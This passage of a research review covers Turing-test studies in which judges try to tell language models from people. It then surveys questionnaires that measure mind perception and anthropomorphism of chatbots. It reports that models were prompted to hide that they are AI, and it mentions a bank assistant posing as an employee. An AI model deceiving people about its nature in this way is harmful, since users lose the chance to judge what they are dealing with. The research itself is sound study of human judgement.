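After each game, judges also moved a slider to show their confidence. The two ends meant complete confidence in the first or second witness, and the middle, marked 0%, meant a total guess. These ratings are not probabilities, but they show whether more confident judges were more often right. According to an appendix to the preprint, confidence tracked accuracy in games with ELIZA and GPT-4o, but less closely with most other witnesses. With GPT-4.5 using a persona, more confident judges tended to be wrong more often.

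That reversal need not mean that judges have become worse at assessing the strength of their impressions. A judge feels sure when one witness seems much more human than the other. If GPT-4.5 usually seems the more human of the two, the stronger her impression, the more likely she is to have picked the machine, so her confident answers will be wrong more often than her hesitant ones. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* found a similar reversal among readers who got no feedback. The reversal is still dangerous in practice, because someone who acts only when she feels sure would act on her worst judgements.

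Judges were not much better at assessing their overall performance. When asked afterwards how accurate they had been, the undergraduates gave estimates that were related to their real accuracy, but the Prolific workers did not.

### More time, and no time limit

Five minutes shared between two witnesses may be too short for a judge to identify the machine, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment in which every game lasted 15 minutes. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, played 396 games and exchanged a median of 22 messages with each witness. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Judges chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa with the persona in 56%, and ELIZA in 17%.

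The fairest comparison is with the Prolific workers in the five-minute games, who chose LLaMa as the human 65% of the time and ELIZA 27%. Both rates were about ten points lower in the long games. The extra time may have helped judges a little, although a drop as large as LLaMa's could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.11). Even so, judges did no better than guessing against either language model.

GPT-5's rate of 59% is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 had reached with Prolific workers. The time limit changed along with the model, so the drop doesn't show that more capable models are easier to catch. The researchers had also picked the persona prompt before GPT-5's release, after a trial in which it worked best with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa.

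In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) removed the time limit and got a very different result. They ran 37 three-party games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each judge sat alone with two laptops, one connected to a human witness in another room and the other to GPT-4-Turbo. Judges could talk for as long as they liked, then labelled one laptop "HUMAN" and the other "COMPUTER". Of the 37 judges, 36 were right, which gives a d′ of about 2.7.

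Temtsin and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that short time limits may explain why machines passed in earlier studies. Judges were no more accurate in longer games than in shorter ones, and the few who finished within five minutes were all correct. Games averaged about 14 minutes, close to the 15 minutes in which Jones and Bergen's judges failed.

Rathi and colleagues' prompt is a more likely explanation. They asked GPT-4-Turbo to make grammatical errors but also to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", while Jones and Bergen asked for slang. Rathi and colleagues' judges often gave excessive formality as a reason for calling a witness an AI. GPT-4-Turbo is also an older model than GPT-4.5. Practising beforehand and having a human witness from their own university community could also have helped the judges. Shared background may have helped Jones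 and Bergen's undergraduates too, who did better than the Prolific workers, but they still judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be the human, over a fellow student, in 69% of games.

The Canterbury team also ran the comparison that Turing proposed as a benchmark. In this game, a man pretends to be a woman, a real woman tries to help the judge, and the judge must say which is which. The team interprets Turing as saying that a machine passes if judges do no better against it than they do in that game. Judges were right in 16 of 37 games, or 43%, which is not reliably different from guessing. So the 50% mark that other researchers use is probably close to what Turing's benchmark would give.

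Asking one's own questions also seems to help less than expected. The students who only read transcripts were 60% accurate, and the judges who had held the conversations were 64% accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an earlier study by the same group the gap was 16 points, but the readers and the judges came from different populations. The live judges could follow up a suspicious answer and see how long each reply took, but either they didn't know what to ask or their questions seldom exposed the machine.

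### Information that judges miss

When a judge cannot tell a machine from a person, the conversation may contain nothing that distinguishes them, or it may contain clues that the judge misses. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. A Turing test alone can't separate the two. The difference matters for erosion because teaching people what to look for can only help if there are clues to find.

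Zhao and colleagues used short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, each ending with a question about what a character was thinking or doing. They paired people's written answers with answers by GPT-4 and, in a second series, by GPT-5, keeping only correct answers so that mistakes would not reveal the source. They had not told the models to imitate people. Each of 3,824 judges read one story with one pair of answers and tried to identify either the human's answer or the AI's, depending on the instructions.

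Zhao and colleagues computed d′ as z(H) − z(F) for a choice between two answers, without correcting for the judge seeing both. Their published values are therefore √2 times too large to compare with those of the other studies in the table above, so the table below also gives them divided by √2. The conversion is rough because the team calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers from only a few judgements.

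| Judges' task | Published d′, GPT-4 | Published d′, GPT-5 | Converted d′, GPT-4 | Converted d′, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Pick the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

The judges did better than chance in all four cases, but their sensitivity was much lower against GPT-5 than against GPT-4. After conversion, even the GPT-4 values are below the 1.14 that Jones and Bergen's judges scored against GPT-4o without a persona. Before conversion, the GPT-4 value for one of the two tasks was above 1.14. The comparison is loose because reading a short answer differs from holding a conversation.

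To measure encoding, the team trained a simple statistical classifier that used twelve features, including length, typing errors, punctuation and needless repetition, to tell the answers apart. It classified 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 correctly and 92.5% of the pairs with GPT-5. So features that the judges had mentioned when explaining their choices still contained most of the information needed to tell the answers apart.

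The task became harder than the classifier's drop of about six points suggests, because its errors more than quadrupled. Under the formula for three-party tests, its d′ fell by about a third, from 3.0 to 2.0. The judges' d′ fell by 43% when they were looking for the AI's answer and by 75% when they were looking for the human's. This suggests that the texts contained less information and that people also made worse use of what remained. The 3.0 figure is uncertain, though, because it is based on a handful of errors in 119 pairs.

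The team measured readout by fitting a second model to predict the judges' choices from the same twelve features, then comparing the weight judges gave each feature with the weight it deserved. Their alignment score is 1 if the two sets of weights match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The score fell from 0.78 with GPT-4 to 0.62 with GPT-5 for judges looking for the AI's answer, and from 0.70 to 0.35 for those looking for the human's. Judges kept treating length as a sign of AI, although GPT-5's answers, unlike GPT-4's, were not noticeably longer than people's. They made little use of the dense punctuation and clean typing that now distinguished the AI's answers.

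A judge may use the right clues without knowing it. Zhao and colleagues call a judge's knowledge of which clues she uses meta-readout, and they measured it by comparing her written explanation with the features that predicted her choice. In the GPT-4 series, people's explanations matched their behaviour moderately well, with an alignment of about 0.63. In the GPT-5 series, when people were looking for the AI's answer, the overlap between the features they named and those that predicted their choices was no greater than chance. This is a reason to treat judges' explanations in any Turing test with caution.

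Zhao and colleagues also used the models as judges. GPT-5 was much better than people at telling its own generation's answers from human ones, with a converted d′ above 1.4 in both tasks and a readout alignment of 0.92. But its explanations matched its choices poorly, with an alignment of 0.30. GPT-4o had been a weak judge in the study by Rathi and colleagues, calling 81% of witnesses human and judging correctly about half the time.

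This experiment comes closer than the persona studies to showing what happens as models improve, because nobody had asked the models to pass for human. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to general improvements in the models, but developers can shorten a model's answers without making it more capable, so the experiment shows the combined effect of ability and default style. The two series also used different judges and different human answers, and the team did not randomly assign people to them.

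Speech gives people more cues than text. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had 397 listeners judge whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. In 2,968 judgements, listeners mistook the systems for humans 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems' ratings suggest that listeners recognised them by their style rather than by any lack of understanding. Raters scored the machines close to people for logical coherence and memory of the conversation, but much lower for rhythm, emotion and fillers such as "um", and marked them down for agreeing and apologising too much.

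Li and colleagues trained an AI judge on ratings of 18 features of the conversations, and it classified 96% of the test recordings correctly, compared with 73% for the human listeners. As with GPT-5's written answers, a judge trained on labelled examples could detect many clues that people missed.

### Experience with chatbots

Findings are mixed on whether people get better at recognising AI as they become more familiar with it. Jones and Bergen found that neither frequency of chatbot use nor knowledge about language models reliably predicted accuracy in either the five-minute or the 15-minute games. Li and colleagues, however, found 78.8% accuracy among the listeners most familiar with AI and 64.2% among the least familiar.

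Zhao and colleagues found that people who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better than others at picking out GPT-5's answer. These frequent users gave less weight to length and more to punctuation and typing errors, as the classifier did. Frequent use made no difference when the task was to pick the human's answer, or in either task with GPT-4.

People who use chatbots may learn how chatbots normally sound, which would explain the results of all three studies. This would help them recognize GPT-5's ordinary prose or a voice whose rhythm remains regular, but not a model playing a slangy teenager. Jones and Bergen's data could test this explanation. If it is right, frequent users should do better than other judges only when the model has no persona. The evidence is weak in any case, because people choose how much they use chatbots. In the speech study, younger listeners also did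 better, so age may account for some of the apparent benefit of familiarity.

People don't seem to learn much from practice without feedback. In Rathi and colleagues' study, readers each judged 50 transcripts without learning which of their answers were right, and they did not improve as they went. Ordinary users of undisclosed chatbots are in a similar position, since few ever find out what they were talking to.

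### Why the results say little about labelled assistants

In nearly all these tests, researchers instructed the machine to pass for human. Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models". Jones and Bergen's prompts told the model never to suggest that it was an AI, and they note that a model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as saying that it is an AI. Li and colleagues' speech systems often volunteered that they were assistants, so the researchers wrote prompts to discourage this and discarded the recordings in which a system still revealed that it was a machine. If they had kept those recordings, listeners would presumably have taken the machines for human even less often.

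The 73% figure therefore measures how often judges took a capable model for a person when it hid its identity behind a character its makers had not given it. It does not measure how often ChatGPT users think they are talking to a person. Some users of labelled chatbots do think a person is typing, but measuring how many requires a test in which the label is visible.

The judges also knew that some witnesses were machines, and their only task was to identify them. A customer chatting with "Maya" on her bank's website has no such warning and is thinking about her bank card. If the bank has told the program to pose as an employee, she may be easier to fool than any judge. But a company that only gives its assistant a friendly name has not tuned a persona to seem more human than a real person, so its customers may make fewer mistakes than judges did with GPT-4.5.

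A Turing test also doesn't measure whether people believe a chatbot has a mind, so the student who apologised to her chatbot could score perfectly on all of these tests.

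## Scales that ask whether a machine has a mind

Psychologists measure beliefs about minds by asking people which mental capacities they think something has. They call attributing such capacities "mind perception", whether or not it is correct. Much of this research builds on an online survey in which people compared a robot with humans, animals and God (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007, *Dimensions of Mind Perception*).

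### Thirteen characters and eighteen capacities

The survey had 13 characters: a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a seven-week-old fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, the respondent, and a sociable robot called Kismet. Respondents saw a picture and a short description of each. They chose one of 18 mental capacities and compared all 78 pairs of characters on it. In the pain survey, for example, they said whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain, on a five-point scale with "Both equally" in the middle. The team analysed 2,399 completed surveys, some of which asked for personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more.

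*Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) contains the full wording. The table lists eight of the 18 capacities, with numbers that the next paragraphs explain.

| Capacity | What respondents compared | Experience loading | Agency loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | feeling hungry | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Pain | experiencing physical or emotional pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Consciousness | having experiences and being aware of things | 0.71 | 0.69 |
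| Thought | thinking | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Communication | conveying thoughts or feelings to others | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Planning | making plans and working toward a goal | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Memory | remembering things | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Self-control | restraining desires, emotions or impulses | 0.18 | 0.97 |

To score a character, the researchers first averaged its comparisons with the other characters for each capacity. Suppose answers run from −2 (the other character has much more) to 2 (this one has much more). If a respondent gives Kismet −2 for hunger against each of the ten living characters and 0 against the dead woman and God, Kismet's average is −20/12, or about −1.7. Averaging over all respondents gives each character one number per capacity.

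Two capacities correlate if the same characters rank high on both. The team used a form of factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that can account for these correlations, and found two. A loading is the correlation between a capacity and a dimension. Hunger loads almost entirely on the first dimension and self-control on the second. The team named the first experience, the capacity to sense and feel, and the second agency, the capacity to plan and act. They then combined each character's 18 averages into a score on each dimension. Kismet's agency score fell between the chimpanzee's and the girl's, while its experience score was about the same as the dead woman's.

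Each dimension correlated strongly with a different moral judgement. Respondents thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). They thought it would be more painful to harm characters with a greater capacity for experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency).

These scores are relative, so they don't measure how much mind people thought Kismet had. If the researchers had replaced God with a stone, Kismet's averages would have risen without anyone thinking differently about robots. Most later researchers instead ask for direct ratings and average them. For example, someone who rates a chatbot at 60 out of 100 for planning and 20 for self-control gives it an agency score of 40.

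### One dimension, two, three or five

Later studies have supported the two-dimensional model, including *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2023), which had 181 participants. But other researchers have found one, three or five dimensions.

Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* that people perceive minds along a single dimension. In four studies, every participant rated at least 40 entities, from chairs and viruses to whales and teenagers, on every capacity in the study. A single dimension accounted for 80% to 85% of the variation in ratings, with rocks near the bottom and adult humans at the top. Apple's voice assistant Siri came just above a fertilised human egg, and Google was slightly higher.

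The 2007 data contain a similar general dimension. Before the final step of the analysis, one dimension accounted for 88% of the variation and a second for 8%. The final step, rotation, turns the axes so that each capacity lies closer to one of them. Based on the published loadings, experience and agency each account for about 48% after rotation. The two teams therefore disagree partly about whether a small second dimension is worth keeping. It is small because most capacities rise together from frogs to adults, but it may matter a great deal for the few entities, such as robots and God, that do not fit this pattern.

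Tzelios and colleagues also used only 11 capacities across their studies. The list in the HRI Scale Database's *Unidimensional Mind Perception* (2025) includes hunger, fear, pain, memory and self-control but not planning, communication or thinking. This choice of capacities could partly explain Siri's low position.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, object that the 2007 method shows how people sort characters, which may differ from how they sort capacities. A respondent who compared characters for joy never had to consider whether joy goes with pain. Weisman and colleagues instead asked each person about 40 capacities of one entity. In their first study, 405 people judged either a beetle or a robot, and the answers formed three groups:

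- **Body:** hunger, pain, tiredness and fear.
- **Heart:** embarrassment, pride, guilt and telling right from wrong.
- **Mind:** remembering, seeing, communicating and working toward a goal.

The same three groups appeared when another 431 people each judged one of 21 entities, including a dog, a fetus, a car and a stapler. This suggests that the body group didn't arise only because a beetle has a living body and a robot doesn't. When the team repeated the 2007 procedure, they got experience and agency again, so the difference in method seems to explain much of the disagreement.

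In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) points out that several of the 2007 capacities belong almost equally to both dimensions, and that agency mixes planning with less obviously related capacities such as memory and morality. With longer lists of capacities, he found three dimensions: affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction, which covers perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. Five dimensions appeared only when he asked 159 people which capacities they would want a robot to have. Even then, his preferred statistical test indicated three, but he could not interpret that solution. The evidence for five is therefore weak, though his 20-item questionnaire can be scored for either three or five.

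The table shows where four familiar capacities fall in each account.

| Study | Pain | Consciousness | Memory | Planning or pursuing goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tzelios and colleagues | single dimension | not asked | single dimension | not asked |
| Gray and colleagues | experience | both, almost equally | agency | agency |
| Weisman and colleagues | body | body | mind | mind |
| Malle | affect | omitted | reality interaction | moral and mental regulation |

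If people come to think that a chatbot remembers more, but change none of their other answers, then on the one-dimensional account they see slightly more mind in it. On the two-dimensional account, they see more agency but no more experience. On Weisman and colleagues' account, the increase is only in the group of capacities called mind, and on Malle's it is only in reality interaction. The chatbot does not seem more able to feel on any of the multidimensional accounts. A claim that people see "more mind" in chatbots is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the capacities.

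A single overall score is especially misleading for chatbots. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental states. Ratings averaged 59 for the ten states concerning intelligence, including memory, planning and reasoning, and 12 for the ten concerning experience, including fear, guilt and pleasure. An overall average of about 36 would describe neither belief. Factor analysis of the answers also gave two dimensions, although the researchers had picked the 20 states to represent them.

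The two sets of ratings also predicted different behaviour. Participants answered questions about the populations of countries and could change their answers after seeing advice labelled as ChatGPT's. Those who rated its intelligence higher took the advice more often, and those who rated its experience higher took it slightly less often. Combining the ratings into a single mind score would hide these opposite relationships.

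### Ratings of robots, chatbots and cars

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of AI systems. Each of the 975 US adults in the study saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 entities, drawn from 14 AI systems and 12 other things. They rated each entity from 0 to 100 on two questions about agency (making plans and exercising self-control) and two about experience (pain and pleasure).

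| Entity | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Adult human | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Highest-rated AI | 39.4 (Cicero) | 16.9 (Jennie) |
| Lowest-rated AI | 21.9 (Jennie) | 4.9 (Roomba) |
| Lowest-rated entity | 4.0 (rock) | 3.6 (plate) |

Agency ratings for Cicero, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, were not reliably different from those for a chicken or a toddler. On experience, ChatGPT's ratings were not reliably different from a rock's, and even Jennie, a robot puppy, scored far below an ant.

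These results suggest that ability and lifelike style affect different ratings. Two game-playing programs, Cicero and AlphaZero, had the highest agency scores, while the humanoid robot Sophia, the companion chatbot Replika and Jennie had the highest experience scores. Of all the AIs in the study, Jennie scored highest on experience and lowest on agency.

Three of the systems, ChatGPT, Replika and the mental-health chatbot Wysa, were chatbots built on language models. They did not differ reliably in agency, but Replika scored slightly higher than the other two for experience. The descriptions presented both Replika and Wysa as empathic, but gave Replika a virtual human-like body and Wysa a penguin's body. A human appearance may therefore have mattered more than empathy.

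This evidence is only suggestive, because the systems differed in many ways at once and participants rated them from descriptions. Participants read that AlphaZero could beat the best human players, and that Jennie had realistic movements and facial expressions. A rating based on two sentences may also differ from one made after months of conversation.

The moral ratings did not always follow the mind ratings. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored 54.6 for moral agency, the highest of any AI and not reliably different from a chimpanzee's score. Moral agency covered how wrong it would be for the car to harm someone and how far it would deserve to be held responsible. Cicero scored higher than the car for mental agency but lower for moral agency. If people came to blame machines more, that would therefore be poor evidence that they saw more mind in machines.

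In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) had members of the public talk to a Replika companion named Jackie for 15 minutes. Before the conversation, participants rated AI in general on the 2007 capacities from 1 to 7, averaging 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. Afterwards, they rated Jackie, averaging 3.92 and 2.29. People who have talked to a chatbot can therefore rate it low on experience, as can people who have only read a description. But the two sets of ratings were of different things, so comparing them cannot show whether the conversation changed anyone's mind.

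Cochinescu (2026) argues in *Perceived AGI* that greater ability may add little to the impression of an inner life, because a highly capable assistant can still seem "flat". He predicts that an assistant will seem more like a mind if it takes the initiative, admits doubt or shows attachment to a particular user. He has no human data yet. His proposed test would keep the underlying model fixed and vary only these behaviours, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth.

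### Consciousness attributed to ChatGPT

Some researchers ask about consciousness directly. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 US adults in July 2023 to rate ChatGPT from 1 (clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly does). 67% chose a rating above 1, and the average was about 26.

Journalists and publicists turned the 67% into a much stronger claim. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reported that most people believe language models are conscious "just like humans", and the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* said in its headline that most people say yes. But the 67% includes anyone who answered 2 out of 100, and someone who doesn't rule out consciousness doesn't necessarily believe in it. An answer of 20 is also ambiguous, because it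 could mean a 20% chance that ChatGPT is conscious or certainty that it is slightly conscious.

People who used such tools more often gave higher ratings. Colombatto told the student newspaper Imprint that the team had expected the opposite, because frequent users might come to see ChatGPT as a tool. The result seems more consistent with erosion than with learning, but a single survey can't show whether the frequent use or the higher ratings came first. Using ChatGPT may make it seem more conscious, or people inclined to see a mind in it may use it more.

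Colombatto and colleagues repeated the question in July and August 2024, in the advice study described above. This time 57% answered above 1 and the average was 21.5. The median was 6, so at least half the participants gave answers close to a flat denial. The fall from 67% to 57% is larger than chance would normally produce between samples of this size (p ≈ 0.01 in a simple test). But the later survey included the advice task, and the researchers suspect that differences between the samples explain the lower ratings.

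The link with chatbot use did not reappear. Participants reported separately how often they used chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Siri, and social AI such as Replika and Character AI. Only social AI use was related to the consciousness ratings, which were about 4.5 points higher for each step up an eight-step frequency scale. For chatbot use, the difference was 0.3 points per step and was not statistically significant.

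The researchers analysed all three kinds of use together, so this is not a clean failure to replicate. If people who use chatbots a lot also tend to use social AI, chatbot use could still be related to the ratings on its own. The later study suggests that the kind of product matters more than the amount of use. Companion apps have a more humanlike style than general assistants, which could explain the difference, but their users may also differ from other people to begin with. The earlier finding that people more familiar with AI attribute more consciousness to it now needs qualification, though *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a 2026 review, still repeats it.

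Consciousness ratings in the 2024 sample were related to both experience and intelligence ratings, though more strongly to experience. This fits the 2007 survey, in which consciousness loaded almost equally on both dimensions. That survey defined consciousness as "having experiences and being aware of things", which helps explain the result, because a person might think ChatGPT is aware of what she typed a minute ago without thinking that it has any experiences.

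### Items that have become true

The main problem with using these scales to detect erosion is that the machines have changed. A person who said in 2007 that a chatbot could not remember earlier conversations was usually right. Some chatbots now store past conversations and use them later. Ladak and colleagues describe AgentGPT, one of their 14 systems, as able to achieve complex goals by splitting instructions into subtasks, which is planning in at least a practical sense. If people now give machines higher ratings for memory and planning, they may have noticed these new abilities.

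An answer can be too high or too low, and its error is the answer minus the right answer. So, for any item:

change in error = change in answer − change in right answer

A rise in users' ratings equals the rise in their error only if the correct rating has stayed the same. If the correct rating has also risen, higher ratings may be more accurate than the old ones, and unchanged ratings may be less accurate than they were.

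Suppose a researcher asks users of an old chatbot and a new one for two separate ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely it is that their chatbot can remember earlier conversations and that it can feel hungry. Only the new chatbot keeps a record of past conversations. Neither has a body or needs food, so the right answer about hunger is 0 for both. The average answers in this table are made up.

| Item | Old: answer | Old: right answer | Old: error | New: answer | New: right answer | New: error |
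|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers earlier conversations | 40 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 100 | −20 |
| Feels hungry | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Average answer | 22 | – | – | 45 | – | – |
| Average size of error | – | – | 22 | – | – | 15 |

The average answer has doubled, from 22 to 45, but users are more accurate overall, because the average size of their errors has fallen from 22 to 15. A researcher who treated the average answer as a measure of how far people humanise chatbots would wrongly report a large increase in false beliefs. Only the separate items show that users have learned something about memory and become more mistaken about hunger, where the error has grown from 4 to 10.

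This problem especially affects agency scores, though some more than others. Colombatto and colleagues included memory, communication and knowing among their intelligence items, and ChatGPT averaged 59. Ladak and colleagues asked only about planning and self-control, and no AI scored above 40. The choice of items probably explains part of the gap, though the studies also differed in other ways. Anyone can observe ChatGPT communicating, but self-control in the 2007 sense requires desires or impulses to restrain.

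Some survey items combine a capacity that machines have gained with one they may lack. The 2007 survey defined communication as "conveying thoughts or feelings to others". A chatbot plainly conveys information, but whether it has thoughts or feelings is disputed. A user who rates it highly may be right that it conveys information and wrong that it has feelings, and researchers cannot tell from the score which she had in mind. A better questionnaire would use separate items. For memory, one item could cover whether the chatbot can recall what a user told it last week, which researchers can check, and another whether remembering feels like anything to it.

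Using only experience items avoids most of these difficulties, but personality is an exception. Gray and colleagues counted it as part of experience and defined it as having traits that make a character unique. Developers can give a chatbot distinctive traits, so a higher personality rating may be correct. The three-dimensional models are more useful here than the two-dimensional one because they group remembering, perceiving and communicating together, separately from hunger, pain and fear. Researchers can then more easily set aside the group of capacities in which machines have improved most.

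The hunger item is the safest because its right answer is known and has not changed, but it is likely to miss many mistaken beliefs. The student who apologised to her chatbot for hurting it would probably still say that it never gets hungry, so the item would not detect her mistaken belief, if she has one. Questions about fear, guilt or emotional pain are closer to what users of companion chatbots might believe, but a researcher would need a benchmark, such as expert opinion, before counting higher scores on them as erosion.

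## Measuring anthropomorphism by questionnaire and from users' words

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human, and it is broader than mind perception. It includes believing that a chatbot feels pain, but also finding its manner friendly or calling a printer stubborn. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires, and computer scientists have begun to measure it from what people write.

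### Why people see human traits in machines

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that three factors determine when people anthropomorphise. The first is how readily a thing brings to mind what people know about humans, and how well that knowledge seems to fit it. The second is the need to understand and predict, which psychologists call effectance motivation. For example, someone who can't work out why a device keeps switching itself off may decide that it "wants" to annoy her. The third is the need for social contact, or sociality motivation, which leads people who lack company to look for it in things that aren't people.

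The theory is older than today's chatbots, so its predictions about them have to be inferred. The table gives one interpretation of what each factor implies for anthropomorphism.

| Factor | More ability | More humanlike style | Longer exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about humans | rises, if better conversation reminds users of people | rises | falls, if users learn how chatbots differ from people |
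| Need to predict | falls if the chatbot becomes more reliable, rises if it becomes harder to explain | unclear | falls as its behaviour becomes familiar |
| Need for contact | little direct effect | rises most among lonely users | depends on whether the chatbot relieves loneliness |

The theory therefore doesn't predict that users' beliefs will generally become less accurate as machines improve. The effect of ability is especially uncertain. *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) found that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism, so a chatbot that stops making baffling mistakes should seem less human. But when a chatbot solves a problem its user could not, the user has something new to explain, and the easiest explanation is that the chatbot worked it out.

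Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, suggest that people attribute more human qualities to humanlike robots in early encounters, when the robots are new and people know little about them, and that a better understanding of the mechanism may later curb this. They also expect some people to keep attributing human qualities much more readily than others.

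Loneliness is a useful test case because it is not evidence about chatbots. If lonely and sociable users had the same conversations with the same chatbot but gave different probabilities that it was conscious, their average error would be at least half the gap, as with randomly assigned style. But lonely users probably have different conversations, so researchers would have to show both groups the same ones.

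### A person's general tendency

Some people see minds almost everywhere. To measure this disposition, Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010), in *Who Sees Human?*, introduced the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ). Its 15 questions all have the same form, such as "To what extent does a car have free will?" HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) lists them all, and they fit into a grid of five mental attributes and three kinds of thing:

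| Attribute | Technology | Nature | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | a car | the average mountain | the average fish |
| Intentions | technology in general | the wind | cows |
| Emotions | a television set | the environment | a cheetah |
| A mind of its own | the average computer | a tree | the average insect |
| Consciousness | the average robot | the ocean | the average reptile |

Respondents answer each question from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very much). *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes the usual scoring, which adds the answers up to a total between 0 and 150. The full form also has 15 control questions about non-mental features, according to *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*. These can help identify people who give high marks to everything.

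A respondent can get a high total without being badly mistaken. Giving the cheetah 10 for emotions adds ten points to the total and giving it 0 adds none, but 10 is probably closer to the truth. A researcher interested in mistakes about machines would do better to report the five technology questions separately.

Even answers to those five are hard to compare across years. In 2010, a person asked about "the average computer" probably pictured a desktop machine. Today she might picture one that talks to her. Her rating could rise because she is picturing a different machine, even if her general tendency to anthropomorphize hasn't changed.

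Critics also say the questions are too abstract. *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale* (2025) notes that many respondents may find such philosophical questions unreasonable, which may explain why adults give low answers. For example, someone who regularly swears at her laptop could still answer 0 when asked whether it has a mind of its own, because any other answer would look silly. The HRI Scale Database review scores the questionnaire's development at 69% because it met nine of 13 guidelines. Among other gaps, its developers did not report the full initial list of questions or how strongly each one related to the underlying dimensions.

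The Anthropomorphism Questionnaire avoids some of this by asking about everyday thoughts, such as suspecting that a computer is slowing down on purpose because the user shouted at it. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* used a nine-item version, which has a clearer structure than the 20-item original. It also has better measurement invariance, meaning that its scores are more likely to mean the same thing for people with different levels of autistic traits. Five of the nine items are about childhood, such as feeling sorry for toys. The chatbots a person uses now should affect those answers less, although the answers depend on memory.

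A person's general tendency to anthropomorphize explains only a little of how they see a particular machine. In *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”* (2026), a study of robot pets, IDAQ scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in how alive people found the robots. The questionnaire could still help researchers determine whether using chatbots makes them seem more conscious, or whether people already inclined to see minds in things use chatbots more. Researchers could give it to people before they begin using a chatbot, then compare heavy and light users who had similar scores at the start.

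### Ratings of one system

To find out how human a particular robot or chatbot seems, researchers most often turn to the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. It has 24 pairs of opposite words, and respondents mark a point between each pair on a five-point scale. The pairs form five subscales: anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. The anthropomorphism pairs are:

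- Fake – Natural
- Machinelike – Humanlike
- Unconscious – Conscious
- Artificial – Lifelike
- Moving rigidly – Moving elegantly

The last pair makes sense only for something with a body, so chatbot researchers tend to drop it, as Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) did in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*. Scores from the four-pair version are not strictly comparable with older scores for robots.

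A more serious fault is that the subscale combines how a machine looks or sounds with what people think it is. Phillips and de Visser separate humanlikeness, a property of the design, from anthropomorphism, which happens in the observer, and note that Godspeed's anthropomorphism subscale includes items of both kinds. Suppose a user gives a chatbot 5 for natural, 4 for humanlike, 1 for conscious and 4 for lifelike, an average of 3.5. After an update makes its prose less stiff, she gives it 5, 5, 1 and 5, and the average rises to 4. She has noticed a real change in style and still thinks the chatbot is unconscious, so the higher score does not reflect a new mistake.

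Swoopes and colleagues' study shows what people may have in mind when they choose these marks. The researchers showed 19 university students and staff a single GPT-4 answer to a question and, separately, sets of ten different answers to the same question. They expected the sets of ten to expose the machine's workings and make it seem less human. They found no significant effect, but a study this small could easily have missed one. One participant gave the top mark for "lifelike" because the ten answers differed, and another pointed out that people also vary their answers. A third found the replies machinelike because they were as formal as a textbook. These reasons are mostly about style, and the wording of the questionnaire invited them. Text can't be conscious or unconscious, yet participants had to rate "the responses" on a scale from one to the other.

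Godspeed's subscales also overlap. The anthropomorphism and animacy scores both include the item "Artificial – Lifelike". Ho and MacDorman (2010), in *Revisiting the uncanny valley theory*, found strong correlations among several subscales when people rated humanlike characters. A user who likes a chatbot may rate it higher on every subscale, and a researcher could then mistake increased liking for increased anthropomorphism.

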